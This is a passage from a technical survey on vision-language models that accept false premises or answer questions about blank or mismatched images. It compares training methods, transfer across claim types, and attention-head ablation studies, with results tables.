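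It may seem odd that correct answers to valid questions could do so much damage. Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to the training loss. For an answer $A$, a question $Q$ and an image $V$, they compare the best model that uses the image with the best one that ignores it. The difference in their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ignore}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{use}} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

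Here $H$ measures how uncertain the answer is, given what follows the bar. Suppose a question has four possible answers and the image always determines which is right. If all four are equally likely beforehand, ignoring the image raises the average loss by log 4, or about 1.39. If the question alone makes one answer 97% likely and the others 1% each, the increase is about 0.17. Training then does little to make the model use the image. Because every training image is valid, the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to a blank one.

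Answer length probably matters too. When Ahmed and colleagues instructed the untrained model to answer directly, its mirage rate rose from 44.7% to 89.9%. Reference answers in the valid-only data have a median length of three tokens, which leaves little room to mention that the image is black. LRV answers can be up to 30 words long, and that length, rather than anything about false premises, may have preserved more of the model's original caution.

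Results from a second judge give further reason to suspect a change of style. This judge sees only the response, so it gives a model no credit for describing what the wrong image shows. It puts the mirage rate at 74.1% for the untrained model and 79.4% after generic refusal training, compared with the main judge's 44.7% and 77.3%. Much of the untrained model's apparent advantage over the refusal-trained model therefore comes from longer answers that describe the wrong image. The same could be true of its advantage over the LRV model.

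Neither baseline is ideal, because the valid-only examples also differ from LRV's in their images and questions. Training on LRV's true instructions alone would show what the false ones add. It would also help to know how well the model learned to reject false claims about valid images, because if this single run of 12,000 examples taught it little about them, it had little to transfer.

### Refusals tied to the wording of a question

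Generic refusal training used the same refusal sentence as training on invalid images, but all its images were valid. The model learned to answer ordinary questions and to refuse unanswerable ones, which came from 36 templates.

The refusals carried over mainly where the test questions resembled those templates. With invalid images, the model still tried to answer about 40% of questions about documents, infographics and text in scenes, which were worded similarly to the templates. In the other seven domains, it tried to answer at least 95%. Ahmed and colleagues infer that the model had learned to refuse based on the question's wording, which is the narrow kind of learning described in the first section.

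The image must still have played some part, because the model declined only two of 500 questions (0.4%) about valid images. If it had relied on wording alone, it would also have refused many valid questions about documents. It seems to have learned something about missing content but applied it mostly to familiar questions.

### From one kind of invalid image to another

Ahmed and colleagues propose TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence), which includes training on all four image conditions. They also trained with some of the conditions left out, which produced something close to a transfer matrix. The figures are mirage rates in percent.

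| Training images | Tested on blank | Tested on same domain | Tested on another domain | Valid questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Valid and blank | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| Valid and same-domain | 62.4 | 25.4 | 5.0 | 10.8 |
| Valid and other-domain | 67.8 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| Valid and both wrong kinds | 21.8 | 15.0 | 1.6 | 26.4 |

The valid-only model is a suitable baseline here because every other run adds to its training data. Training on blank images eliminated mirages on blank images but had almost no effect on mirages on wrong images, with transfer ratios of 0.03 for the same domain and 0.05 for other domains. A model can decline a black image just by noticing that it is black, without comparing it with the question.

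Training on wrong images from the same domain transferred better than training on wrong images from other domains. It worked as well as direct training when the test images came from other domains, with a ratio of 1.03, while the ratio in the opposite direction was 0.67. This asymmetry makes sense because a model can tell from the general subject alone that a restaurant receipt doesn't match a question about a chest X-ray. When the question comes with someone else's X-ray, the model has to look for the particular thing in question, and a model that can do this will also catch the receipt. But training on same-domain images also made the model decline more valid questions.

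Another run suggests that a few hard examples can be enough. Ahmed and colleagues replaced both kinds of wrong image with random ones, about 85% of which came from another domain. Training on these and blank images reduced same-domain mirages to 16.2%, compared with 17.0% for the carefully chosen images. About 900 of the 6,000 random images came from the right domain, which may explain the result.

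Even the fully trained model may not check images carefully, because it made more errors when the wrong image resembled the correct one. Ahmed and colleagues sorted same-domain images by their similarity to the correct image, and one training run produced mirages on 1.8% of the least similar third and 37.5% of the most similar third. Much of this gap reflects differences between domains, because X-rays resemble each other more than other pictures do. Sorting the images within each domain gave rates of 14.6% and 22.6%.

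The model may therefore have learned to detect whether an image broadly suits a question, which would not help it detect that a question mentions three women instead of two. SigLIP, a model that scores how well images and texts match, did about as well as TIDE at detecting invalid images for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without any such training. TIDE did better on most of the other models, and it preserved more correct answers to valid questions with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

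### New domains and the cost in valid questions

The learned refusals carry over to new subjects. Ahmed and colleagues left one of the ten domains out of training at a time, repeated this with three random seeds, and tested each model on the missing domain. The mirage rate was lower than the untrained model's in all 30 cases. It averaged 9.0%, close to the 8.5% for training on all ten domains. The two figures come from slightly different training recipes, because the full version of TIDE has an earlier stage in which the model learns to match questions with their correct images, and that stage can't leave out a domain.

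The full version also worked on MMStar, whose questions and images were not part of the training. On 1,028 of its questions, the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%. Accuracy on the original images was 56.3% before training and 56.7% after. The share of valid questions that the model declined to answer rose from 0.7% to 2.7%. But the invalid images were again black, from a similar category or from a different one, so the test shows transfer to new questions and images but not to a new kind of problem.

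HallusionBench comes closer to testing transfer in the opposite direction, from invalid images to false claims about valid ones. Its questions are yes-or-no, and many are about charts and pictures edited to change the correct answer. Accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after, a difference well within the margin of error. Under a simpler scoring rule, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, with the largest losses on edited images. A model can evidently become much better at declining unrelated images without becoming more accurate about the details of related ones.

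On TIDE's own benchmark, the increase in declined valid questions was larger and very unpredictable. Across 15 training runs on ten base models, the full version reduced mirage rates from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 2.6% of valid questions before training. After four runs that differed only in their random seed, it declined between 3.5% and 25.0%. InternVL3-8B declined 6.2% of valid questions after one run and 44.3% after another.

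The runs with the fewest mirages declined the most valid questions, so the runs differed largely in how readily they refused. Ahmed and colleagues adjusted this after training by making the first token of the refusal less likely. In one run, this reduced the share of valid questions declined from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised the mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%. When they adjusted two runs to decline equally often, the mirage rates differed by at most 2.7 points, compared with 8.1 without the adjustment. In other premise-correction experiments that report only one run for each kind of training, including FINER's, apparent differences between kinds of training could partly reflect this variation between runs.

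### SFT and DPO on unanswerable questions

TIDE's final stage and LRV-Instruction both use SFT. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with DPO on questions that the image can't answer. It used MoHoBench, which has four categories of questions: those with false premises, those that depend on missing context, vague ones, and subjective or philosophical ones.

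The training data included all four categories. Suresh and colleagues give a breakdown for half of the 10,000 training examples. In that half, 1,397 examples had false premises, and each of the other categories had more than 1,000. The 900 test questions and their 176 images were new. The experiment can therefore show how well each method teaches refusal on familiar kinds of question, but not whether refusal transfers to new kinds.

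The table shows the percentage of test questions that each model refused, first without and then with an added sentence telling it to refuse if the image doesn't contain enough evidence. The last column gives the percentage of mixed responses when that sentence was not added. A mixed response says the question can't be answered but tries to answer it anyway.

| Model | Training | Refused, no instruction | Refused, with instruction | Mixed responses |
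|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | None | 13.9 | 40.9 | 1.8 |
| InternVL3-2B | SFT | 87.7 | 99.7 | 27.9 |
| InternVL3-2B | DPO | 40.4 | 75.1 | 2.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | None | 26.6 | 65.4 | 1.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | SFT | 90.3 | 98.3 | 17.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | DPO | 31.1 | 70.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 34.7 | 65.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SFT | 94.9 | 99.9 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DPO | 88.7 | 92.8 | 24.1 |

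SFT made all three models refuse most questions, but many of the responses were mixed. DPO raised the refusal rate by only 4.5 points for InternVL3-8B but by 54 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The Qwen run also produced more mixed responses than any other DPO run. Mixed responses thus seem to be common when refusals increase sharply, whichever method causes the increase.

For InternVL3-8B, the added sentence raised refusals from 26.6% to 65.4% without any training, a far larger effect than DPO had. The model must already have been able to recognize many of these questions as unanswerable, or at least to treat them differently when prompted. But moving the sentence from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about 8 points in both InternVL models and raised them by 15 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. An increase in refusals is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at recognizing missing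 evidence.

SFT looks much better on MoHoBench than in FINER, where it lowered the scores on objects and attributes. But MoHoBench has no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

Suresh and colleagues checked for this in two ways. None of the trained models refused to describe any of the 176 images, and their accuracy on MMMU, a test of college-level subjects, did not clearly change. This shows that the models don't refuse everything, but a request for a description doesn't presuppose anything specific about the image. As with HalluVL-DPO, a model could pass such checks and still reject many true presuppositions.

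Researchers could use the dataset to test transfer properly by leaving the false-premise questions out of training, as Ahmed and colleagues did with whole domains, and then testing the model on those questions and on true versions of them. The untrained models already refused false-premise questions more often than any other category, at rates from 28.2% to 71.3%, so researchers would have to compare the result with this high baseline.

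## JBA and MMMC: training on many claim types at once

LRV-Instruction groups several kinds of falsehood under each label, so it can't be used to measure what a model gains from training on each kind. Two datasets from 2025, JBA and MMMC, separate the types of false premise more clearly, and each team trained models on all of its types at once. Training on varied types may be a good way to teach a general habit of checking, but a model trained on every type can do well on all of them without that habit. Neither team tried leaving a type out of training to see whether the model could still correct it.

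### Thirteen categories from one pipeline

Li and colleagues built JBA (Judge Before Answer) from photographs in Visual Genome, a large annotated collection. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B receives a photograph and a category, such as number or image text, and looks for a fact of that kind. If it finds one, it writes a short caption around the fact. A language model, Qwen3-32B, then replaces the fact with a false one and writes a question that mentions the falsehood in passing but is about something else. For the café photograph, the question might be "Who is sitting outside the café with the CLOSED sign?" Qwen3-32B also writes questions that keep the true fact.

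JBA combines presuppositions, many claim types and true questions, which few other datasets do. Li and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first with SFT and then with a version of GRPO they call JBA-GRPO. The model has to write out its reasoning before it answers, and its response is scored with three rewards. The format reward checks the structure, the answer reward checks the final answer, and the reasoning reward is given if a language model judges that the reasoning is coherent and relevant and supports the answer. Without the reasoning reward, a response could get the full reward even if its reasoning contradicted its answer.

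The table shows accuracy before and after training, in percent.

| Level | Categories | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Existence, visual attributes, number, state, image text, symbols | 77.7 | 81.1 |
| Cognitive | Spatial relations, interactions, parts and wholes, emotions, scene | 71.2 | 75.5 |
| Reasoning | Logical relations, common sense | 84.3 | 86.8 |
| All | All thirteen | 75.9 | 79.5 |

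The model seems to have become better at catching false premises without objecting more often to true ones. Li and colleagues also report that its objections were justified 84.0% of the time before training and 86.2% after, and its acceptances 70.9% of the time before and 74.9% after. Together with the overall accuracy, these figures imply that about half the test premises were false. The model caught roughly 64% of the false ones before training and 70% after, and accepted 88% to 89% of the true ones both times.

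The gain is small, however. Li and colleagues give margins of ±0.04 and ±0.03 for the two overall scores, without units. These are probably proportions, meaning 4 points and 3 points, because sampling margins of 0.04 and 0.03 percentage points would require millions of questions. The 3.6-point gain would then be about as large as the uncertainty in either score, although comparing the two models question by question might show the gain more clearly.

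### What "unseen" means in JBA

Li and colleagues write that reinforcement learning makes the model more robust, "particularly when dealing with novel or unseen examples". The test questions may be new to the model, but they come from the same pipeline and the same thirteen categories as the training questions. The results can therefore show only that the model handles new questions of familiar kinds, not that it would catch a misquoted sign if its training had never included one. Li and colleagues also don't report how the model did after SFT alone, so the results can't show that reinforcement learning made it more robust.

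Li and colleagues report scores only for the three levels, not for individual categories, so their results don't show which categories improved. If the six perceptual categories are equal in size, a 20-point gain on absent objects alone would account for almost all of the 3.4-point rise at that level, even if scores on numbers and image text stayed the same. The rise at the cognitive level must come from other categories, but the training included those too.

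The wording of the questions may also reveal which premises are false. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, checked several benchmarks for this problem by training a small classifier on the questions without the images. On one benchmark, MM-UPD, the classifier separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 90% accuracy. Li and colleagues report no such check. If Qwen3-32B's false facts tend to be less plausible than the true ones, a model could learn to spot them in all thirteen categories without using the photographs.

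The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B give some reason to suspect this. By the same calculation as above, the untrained model caught about half of JBA's false premises, but it rejected only 5.85% of the false presuppositions in HalluScope. JBA's test prompt may make models more likely to judge the premise, which would also explain the difference. Running the test with blank images would help settle this.

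### Three types of conflict in MMMC

*Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses fewer claim types but reports results for each. Its dataset, MMMC (Multimodal Modality Conflict), has 20,000 questions about Visual Genome photographs. GPT-4o-mini changed one element of an existing question about each photograph so that the question conflicted with the image.

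The conflicts concern existence, attributes or relations. One existence conflict is a question about the fins of a fish in a photograph of a hummingbird. One attribute conflict is a question about what is behind "the blue trolley" when no trolley is blue. A relation conflict might put a cat on the table when it is on the floor. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the reference answers, using a description of the conflict so that it wouldn't misread the image, and human annotators checked the results.

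Zhang and colleagues tried three remedies: prompting the model to check whether the image contains the "mentioned information" before answering, SFT on 10,000 examples, and reinforcement learning on only 1,000. They kept reinforcement learning short because longer training made the models collapse. The reward was +1 if a language model judged that the answer matched the reference and −1 if it didn't.

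The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged to have accepted the false premise, so lower is better. Zhang and colleagues also used Llama-3.3-70B as a judge, but that model had supplied the rewards during training.

| Model | Method | Objects | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 42.3 | 54.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Prompt | 31.5 | 44.3 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | SFT | 25.0 | 31.1 | 57.4 |
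| Qwen2-VL-7B | Reinforcement learning | 13.6 | 26.3 | 39.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | None | 60.9 | 76.1 | 80.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Prompt | 41.7 | 55.0 | 74.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | SFT | 34.0 | 53.9 | 64.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Reinforcement learning | 22.2 | 39.7 | 56.1 |

Relations were the hardest type both before and after training. Reinforcement learning worked best on every type, but its results varied between runs. For Qwen2-VL-7B on relations, the standard deviation over three runs was 8 points.

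The measured effect of SFT on relations depends heavily on the judge. Qwen2-VL-7B improved by 5 points when GPT-4o judged the answers and by 23 when Llama did. The prompt helped Qwen2-VL-7B by about 10 points on every type, but it raised the share of false premises that the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B accepted from 40.6% to 60.0%.

Zhang and colleagues divided the questions at random into 18,000 for training and 2,000 for testing, so every type appears in both sets. The reported percentages fit a test set with 1,311 object conflicts but only 318 attribute conflicts and 371 relation conflicts. If the training data has the same proportions, the 1,000 examples for reinforcement learning included only about 160 attribute conflicts. Yet Qwen2-VL-7B's acceptance of false attributes fell by 28 points, almost as much as its acceptance of absent objects.

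Practice with absent objects may have helped with attributes, as it did in FINER, or 160 examples may be enough. A run without attribute conflicts would distinguish between these explanations, and the data for it already exists.

A third possibility is that the model mostly learned to object. Every question in MMMC has a false premise, in both training and testing. Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on nine general benchmarks. Qwen2-VL-7B's scores barely changed on most of them, so it hadn't started refusing everything. But as with HalluVL-DPO, these benchmarks can miss cases where a model rejects a true premise.

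### What SpuriVerse adds about variety

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does hold out types, but its benchmark covers a different visual failure. It tests spurious correlations, in which something in an image leads a model towards the wrong answer. For example, a model may answer that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, although the sun is shining.

Yang and colleagues started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o and human annotators picked out errors that seemed to come from a misleading feature. For each one, an image generator made ten scenes with the feature and ten without it. A question stayed in the benchmark only if the feature lowered at least one model's accuracy by at least 30 points. This left 124 types, each with one real image and ten synthetic ones that contain the misleading feature.

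The data was split by type, with 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. If the umbrella was in the test set, no umbrella example was in the training data. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in percent. Before training, the model answered 35.0% of all 124 real questions correctly and scored 35.2% in the held-out tests.

| Fine-tuned on | Held-out types, real images | Ordinary questions |
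|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Real misleading images | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Synthetic misleading images | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Synthetic misleading images and ordinary questions | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can learn, as a general skill, to ignore shortcuts and attend to the whole scene. The rise to 78.4% is large, even though each test set has only about 25 real questions. Training on ordinary questions didn't help, so the gain must come from the misleading ones.

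But the model also lost 14 points on ordinary questions, which suggests a simpler explanation. Random guessing gets 40.7% of the real misleading questions right, so many of them must have only two or three options. If the model learned to avoid whichever answer first looks right, which would resemble over-rejection, it would do better on these questions and worse on ordinary ones.

It is also unclear how much the variety of types mattered. The real and synthetic training sets cover the same types, but the synthetic one has ten times as many images, so the jump from 45.6% to 78.4% came from more examples of each type or from something about synthetic images, not from additional types. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced some of the misleading types with ordinary questions. Accuracy on held-out types rose with the number of misleading types, but the share of misleading questions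 rose too. Keeping that share fixed while changing the number of types would isolate the effect of variety.

SpuriVerse is only analogous to a test of false premises, because each question has a right answer among its options and the model never has to tell the user that something is wrong. Its types are also much narrower than claim types. All 124 fall into six categories, and two of them, visually dominant objects and objects that often appear together, account for 70% of the types. Generalizing from umbrellas to ski poles is more like generalizing from questions about an absent dog to questions about an absent bridge than from questions about an absent dog to questions that state a wrong number.

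### Held-out counts, image text and spatial relations

No published study appears to have held out false counts, misquoted text or false spatial relations while training a model to correct other false premises. There is little evidence even on training models directly on false claims about image text or spatial relations. JBA includes both but doesn't report them separately, MMMC's relation conflicts mix spatial relations with others, and MAD-Bench has 51 text questions but only tests models.

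He and Chen come fairly close with VAD-R, a dataset of 1,852 questions about natural photographs: 44% concern counting, 28% attributes, 14% location and 14% text or symbols. Half the questions are unanswerable, and the training questions cover all four skills. They also removed questions whose wording revealed the answer, and on the final test set a classifier given only the questions did no better than guessing.

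The Rep2Act training method makes the model choose a token for "answerable" or "unanswerable" before it writes anything else. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the share of test questions that the model rightly answered or rightly declined rose from 56.7% to 86.3%, with high scores on all four skills. On two outside benchmarks, the gains were smaller, from 53.3% to 56.8% on TUBench and from 50.6% to 55.4% on UNK-VQA. These benchmarks differ from VAD-R in their images and in how their creators made the questions unanswerable, so the small gains don't show which difference the model failed to handle. A question can also be unanswerable without containing a false premise, such as when it asks for the text of a sign that is too small to read.

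The closest test with a held-out category comes from image editing. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model, which can read and generate images, to refuse impossible edits. The training used 38,224 pairs of possible and impossible requests in seven categories. In six categories, both requests in a pair concern the same photograph. In the seventh, the model has to draw a path through a maze, and the impossible version has one extra wall that blocks the only route. The instruction is the same for both mazes, so the wording can't reveal which one is impossible.

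Shi and colleagues then repeated the training twice, once without the mazes and once without the changes in motion. The table gives the success rate on the left-out category, in percent, with the transfer ratio in the last column.

| Task | Starting model | Trained without the category | Trained with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing impossible mazes | 0.0 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 0.98 |
| Solving possible mazes | 51.3 | 48.0 | 88.0 | −0.09 |
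| Refusing impossible motion edits | 0.7 | 90.7 | 91.3 | 0.99 |

Refusal transferred almost completely, but skill at drawing the path did not transfer. The model trained without mazes still solved nearly half of the possible ones, so it can't have refused mazes indiscriminately. Each result comes from a single training run, but a rise from 0% to 94% is too large to be chance variation between runs.

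The motion result is weaker evidence for transfer between claim types, because the categories describe the edit, not what is false about the request. For example, one category includes a request to tilt "the second wine glass from the right" when there is only one glass, and another includes a request to move "the second superhero from the left" when there is only one superhero. A model trained on the remaining categories has probably seen many requests involving missing objects like these. The mazes are a better test because nothing is missing from them. The maze results show that a learned refusal can extend to a very different kind of impossibility, but they don't show that a model trained this way would correct a false count in a conversation.

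The explanations in the training data may have contributed to this success. For each impossible request, the model learned to state which requirement it couldn't meet before refusing. Shi and colleagues also trained a model on all seven categories with generic refusals in place of these explanations. It refused only 41.3% of impossible mazes, compared with 96.0% for the model trained with explanations. In the other six categories, the drop was much smaller, from 92.4% to 86.6%. Both models were tested on categories they had trained on, so the comparison doesn't show that explanations improve transfer. But it supports the idea behind JBA's reasoning reward, at least for errors that a model has to work out from the image.

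## From counts to colours: whether one internal mechanism serves several claim types

The experiments so far infer what a model has learned from its answers. Researchers can also look inside a model for the parts that make it accept a false premise, and check whether the same parts are involved across several claim types. If false counts and false colours share a mechanism, one change to the model could reduce both errors, and it should be easier to train the model to check premises in general. If each claim type has its own mechanism, training may have to cover each type separately.

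### Switching off an attention head

A vision-language model converts the words of a prompt and the pieces of an image into a sequence of tokens, each represented by a list of numbers that the model updates layer by layer. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between tokens. For example, one head might carry the number in "three cats" to the last token before the model's answer. A model with 7 billion parameters has hundreds of heads.

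Researchers find out what a head contributes by disabling it and seeing how the answers change, which is called ablation. In mean ablation, they replace the head's output at every token with its average over all the tokens:

$$\tilde{H}_t = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} H_s$$

Here $H_s$ is the head's original output at token $s$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $\tilde{H}_t$ is the replacement. If a head outputs 6 at the word "three" and 0 at the other five tokens, the replacement is 1 at all six. The average output stays the same, but the replacement gives later layers no information about which word the 6 came from.

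### Counts that are too high

Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, applied this method to false counts. They tested LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Janus-Pro-7B on images from CountBench, a counting benchmark. They first asked each model how many objects an image contained and kept only the images it counted correctly, so an inability to count can't explain most of the later errors. They then gave the model a prompt with a number one to five too high, such as "Describe the 4 waterlilies in the image" when there were three.

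With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number. They accepted the false number in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. With more than four objects, acceptance approached 80% to 90%, and the size of the overstatement hardly mattered. Models even described fifty-nine cats in an image of nine. LLaVA-OneVision accepted such extreme numbers less often than the other two.

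The change after four objects seems to reflect confidence. When asked directly, the models gave the true number a high probability for up to four objects. From five onwards, they shifted some probability to neighbouring numbers, though their answers were still right. The correlation between these probabilities and accepting the prompt was moderate in Qwen2-VL (0.37) and Janus-Pro (0.46), but only 0.1 in LLaVA-OneVision.

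*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) proposes a rule that fits this pattern, in which a model combines evidence from text and image with its prior beliefs but is biased in how much weight it gives each source. Under this rule, a model can favour images in general and still follow the text when the visual evidence is weak. If the rule is right, training could reduce a bias towards text for every claim type, but the benefit would be small wherever the model gets only weak evidence from the image.

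### Finding the heads

Rudman and colleagues disabled one head at a time and measured how often the description switched from the false number to the true one. Disabling a single head in the first layer corrected 49% of LLaVA-OneVision's errors, 39% of Qwen2-VL's and 31% of Janus-Pro's. They then disabled the best heads in groups of different sizes and kept the most effective group, which had ten heads for LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro and three for Qwen2-VL. Disabling ten heads in Qwen2-VL corrected only 3% of its errors, compared with 67% for three, so disabling the other seven probably impairs the model.

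With the chosen heads disabled, the models rarely repeated the false number. The share of descriptions with the true number rose from 45.7% to 77.8% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 37.7% to 70.7% in Qwen2-VL and from 30.5% to 70.9% in Janus-Pro. Judging by the published breakdown of replies, another 13% to 16% gave a third number, compared with 3% to 9% before. Disabling the heads therefore stopped the copying more completely than it restored correct counting.

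Every false count was too high, as in MAD-Bench, and so resembled a claim that an absent object was present. A test on colours is more informative, because a false colour doesn't add an object to the scene.

### The same heads and false colours

For that test, Rudman and colleagues used 493 images from the Visual CounterFact dataset and prompts such as "Describe the purple banana" for an image of a yellow banana. The false colours were one to three steps from the true colour on a colour wheel (orange, yellow and green for a red object). The researchers disabled the heads they had found with counts and did not search for new ones.

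The table shows the percentage of replies that accepted the false premise before and after. The last two columns give the share of these errors that disappeared.

| Model | False counts accepted | False colours accepted | Count errors removed | Colour errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6 → 1.4 | 99.0 → 4.8 | 97% | 95% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5 → 3.2 | 79.7 → 20.3 | 94% | 75% |
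| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1 → 10.2 | 85.2 → 44.6 | 84% | 48% |

Rudman and colleagues describe the reduction for colours as between 40% and 95%, but the lower figure is in percentage points. Janus-Pro's rate fell by 40.6 points, almost half of its errors. Removing the heads was therefore about as effective for colours as for counts in LLaVA-OneVision, somewhat less effective in Qwen2-VL, and much less effective in Janus-Pro. Nobody has tested removing heads selected on colours, so we can't calculate an equivalent of a transfer ratio, and we don't know the best possible result for Janus-Pro.

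LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL are also not independent cases, because both are built on the same language model, Qwen2. They share their two most influential heads and five of their top ten, and all three heads removed from Qwen2-VL are among the ten removed from LLaVA-OneVision. The effect carried over least in Janus-Pro, the only one of the three models built on a different language model.

This overlap suggests that the copying comes from the language model and not from the parts that process images. Many of the heads are in the first layer, where the model has barely begun to combine words and image. *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (2024) had already found heads that contribute to false-premise errors in text-only language models.

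Rudman and colleagues compared the chosen heads with random ones only on the counting task, so some of the effect on colours could come from disabling any group of heads. That seems unlikely to explain much of it, because in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026), disabling random heads left the error rates of five models almost unchanged. Disabling heads that promote errors lowered the rates, and disabling heads that resist errors raised them.

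The ablation barely hurt direct counting. Accuracy rose by 4.4 points in LLaVA-OneVision and 0.8 in Qwen2-VL, and fell by 0.9 in Janus-Pro. Some scores fell on broader tests, which included CalTech101 (object recognition), MM-Vet (general ability) and POPE.

### Describing the image without correcting the user

A reply can pass this test without correcting the premise. "The yellow banana" counts as a success because it gives the true colour, even though it doesn't tell the user that the banana isn't purple. Replies that mention no colour also count as successes. Excluding these replies, the success rates after ablation are 79% for LLaVA-OneVision, 70% for Qwen2-VL and 45% for Janus-Pro. The published examples for counts are similar. When a prompt mentions too many wine glasses, the altered Qwen2-VL simply describes two.

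Ablation may therefore remove an obstacle to premise correction without making the model object to the false premise. The training experiments with HalluVL-DPO and Antidote already suggested that recognizing an error and objecting to it are partly separate skills.

It is also unclear how the altered models handle true premises. When the prompt contained the right number, ablation made Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision less likely to output that number as a word, although Qwen2-VL became more likely to output it as a digit. A model that stops copying from the prompt might also lose true details that are hard to see in the image, such as the name of a person the user has identified.

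### How far a shared mechanism might reach

Prompts with false counts and prompts with false colours have almost the same form. Both are requests to describe an object, with one false word before the noun. If the prompt is "Describe the dog" and the image has no dog, the model has nothing to describe once it stops copying the prompt. If the prompt contains a false spatial relation, every object in it may be present and correctly named. The heads could therefore be specific to copying a word that modifies a noun, which would cover counts and colours but not absent objects or relations.

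Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, tested whether a mechanism found with objects also works for colours. They paired images with false captions, such as a picture of a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked Qwen2.5-VL what was in the image or the caption. They used object conflicts to find an attention head that promoted the image's answer, then multiplied that head's output by ten. Accuracy on questions about the image rose from 91.7% to 96.3% for objects and from 59.4% to 63.1% for the colours of birds. The change removed more than half of the errors about objects but less than a tenth of those about colours. Many of the remaining colour errors may be perceptual, since the birds' colours are often subtle.

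Amplifying this head also lowered accuracy on questions about the colour in the caption from 78.1% to 43.5%, so it favours the image even when the user asks about the text. Another, more selective head promoted whichever source the user had asked about. Amplifying it helped with objects, but for bird colours it raised accuracy by only 1.4 points on questions about the image and lowered it by 4.9 points on questions about the caption. The selective head is closer to what premise correction requires, but it transferred less well to colours.

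Results are also mixed when the image conflicts with a model's expectations rather than with a user's claim. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested cases such as a pirate with an eagle on the shoulder instead of a parrot. They found 20 heads in each model that write the answer shown in the image into the output. Amplifying these heads corrected 12% to 33% of errors on new images from the same dataset, depending on the model. On a second dataset, amplifying them worked better than amplifying random heads in only five of nine models.

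Those heads are mostly in the second half of the network, while the ones that copy false counts are in the early and middle layers. Models may therefore use different mechanisms to follow a prompt and to follow an expectation, and a question about seagulls at an empty beach involves both. The mechanism can also vary between models, even for one claim type. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), the heads that resolve conflicts about colour shift their attention between image and text in Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, but not in PaliGemma.

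Ablation is still better evidence about mechanisms than finding that a model's activations contain the right answer. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) found the right answers in the middle layers of three models that had answered wrongly. But altering the activations in those layers had little effect on the output, so the models apparently were not using that information. Disabling the heads for false counts, by contrast, changed what the models wrote.

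The colour result therefore makes general correction more plausible, because in at least some models a shared mechanism carries different false details into the answer. It doesn't show that training would change that mechanism. Rudman and colleagues chose the heads deliberately and switched them off completely, while training adjusts many weights at once in whatever way lowers the loss. A further study could train models on absent objects, then check whether these heads weaken and whether the models in which they do also improve on counts and colours.

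### Measuring answers to a blank image

Two failed attempts at DPO show how training can miss such a target. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, wanted to stop models from answering questions about images that they hadn't really used. To diagnose the problem, they replace the image with a black one and ask the same question. They use four measures:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
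| Latent Anomaly Detection (LAD) | How much the black image raises the likelihood of sentences such as "The image is completely black" |
| Visual Necessity Score (VNS) | How much the probabilities of the next words change when the image is replaced |
| CS | How much more likely the model finds its own answer to the black image than the best fixed refusal sentence |
| Blind shortcut rate | The share of questions for which the model gives an answer about the black image instead of refusing |

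LAD compares the likelihood score $S$ of each refusal sentence $a$ with the two images, for the same question $q$, and takes the largest difference:

$$\text{LAD} = \max_a \big[S(a \mid \text{black}, q) - S(a \mid \text{original}, q)\big]$$

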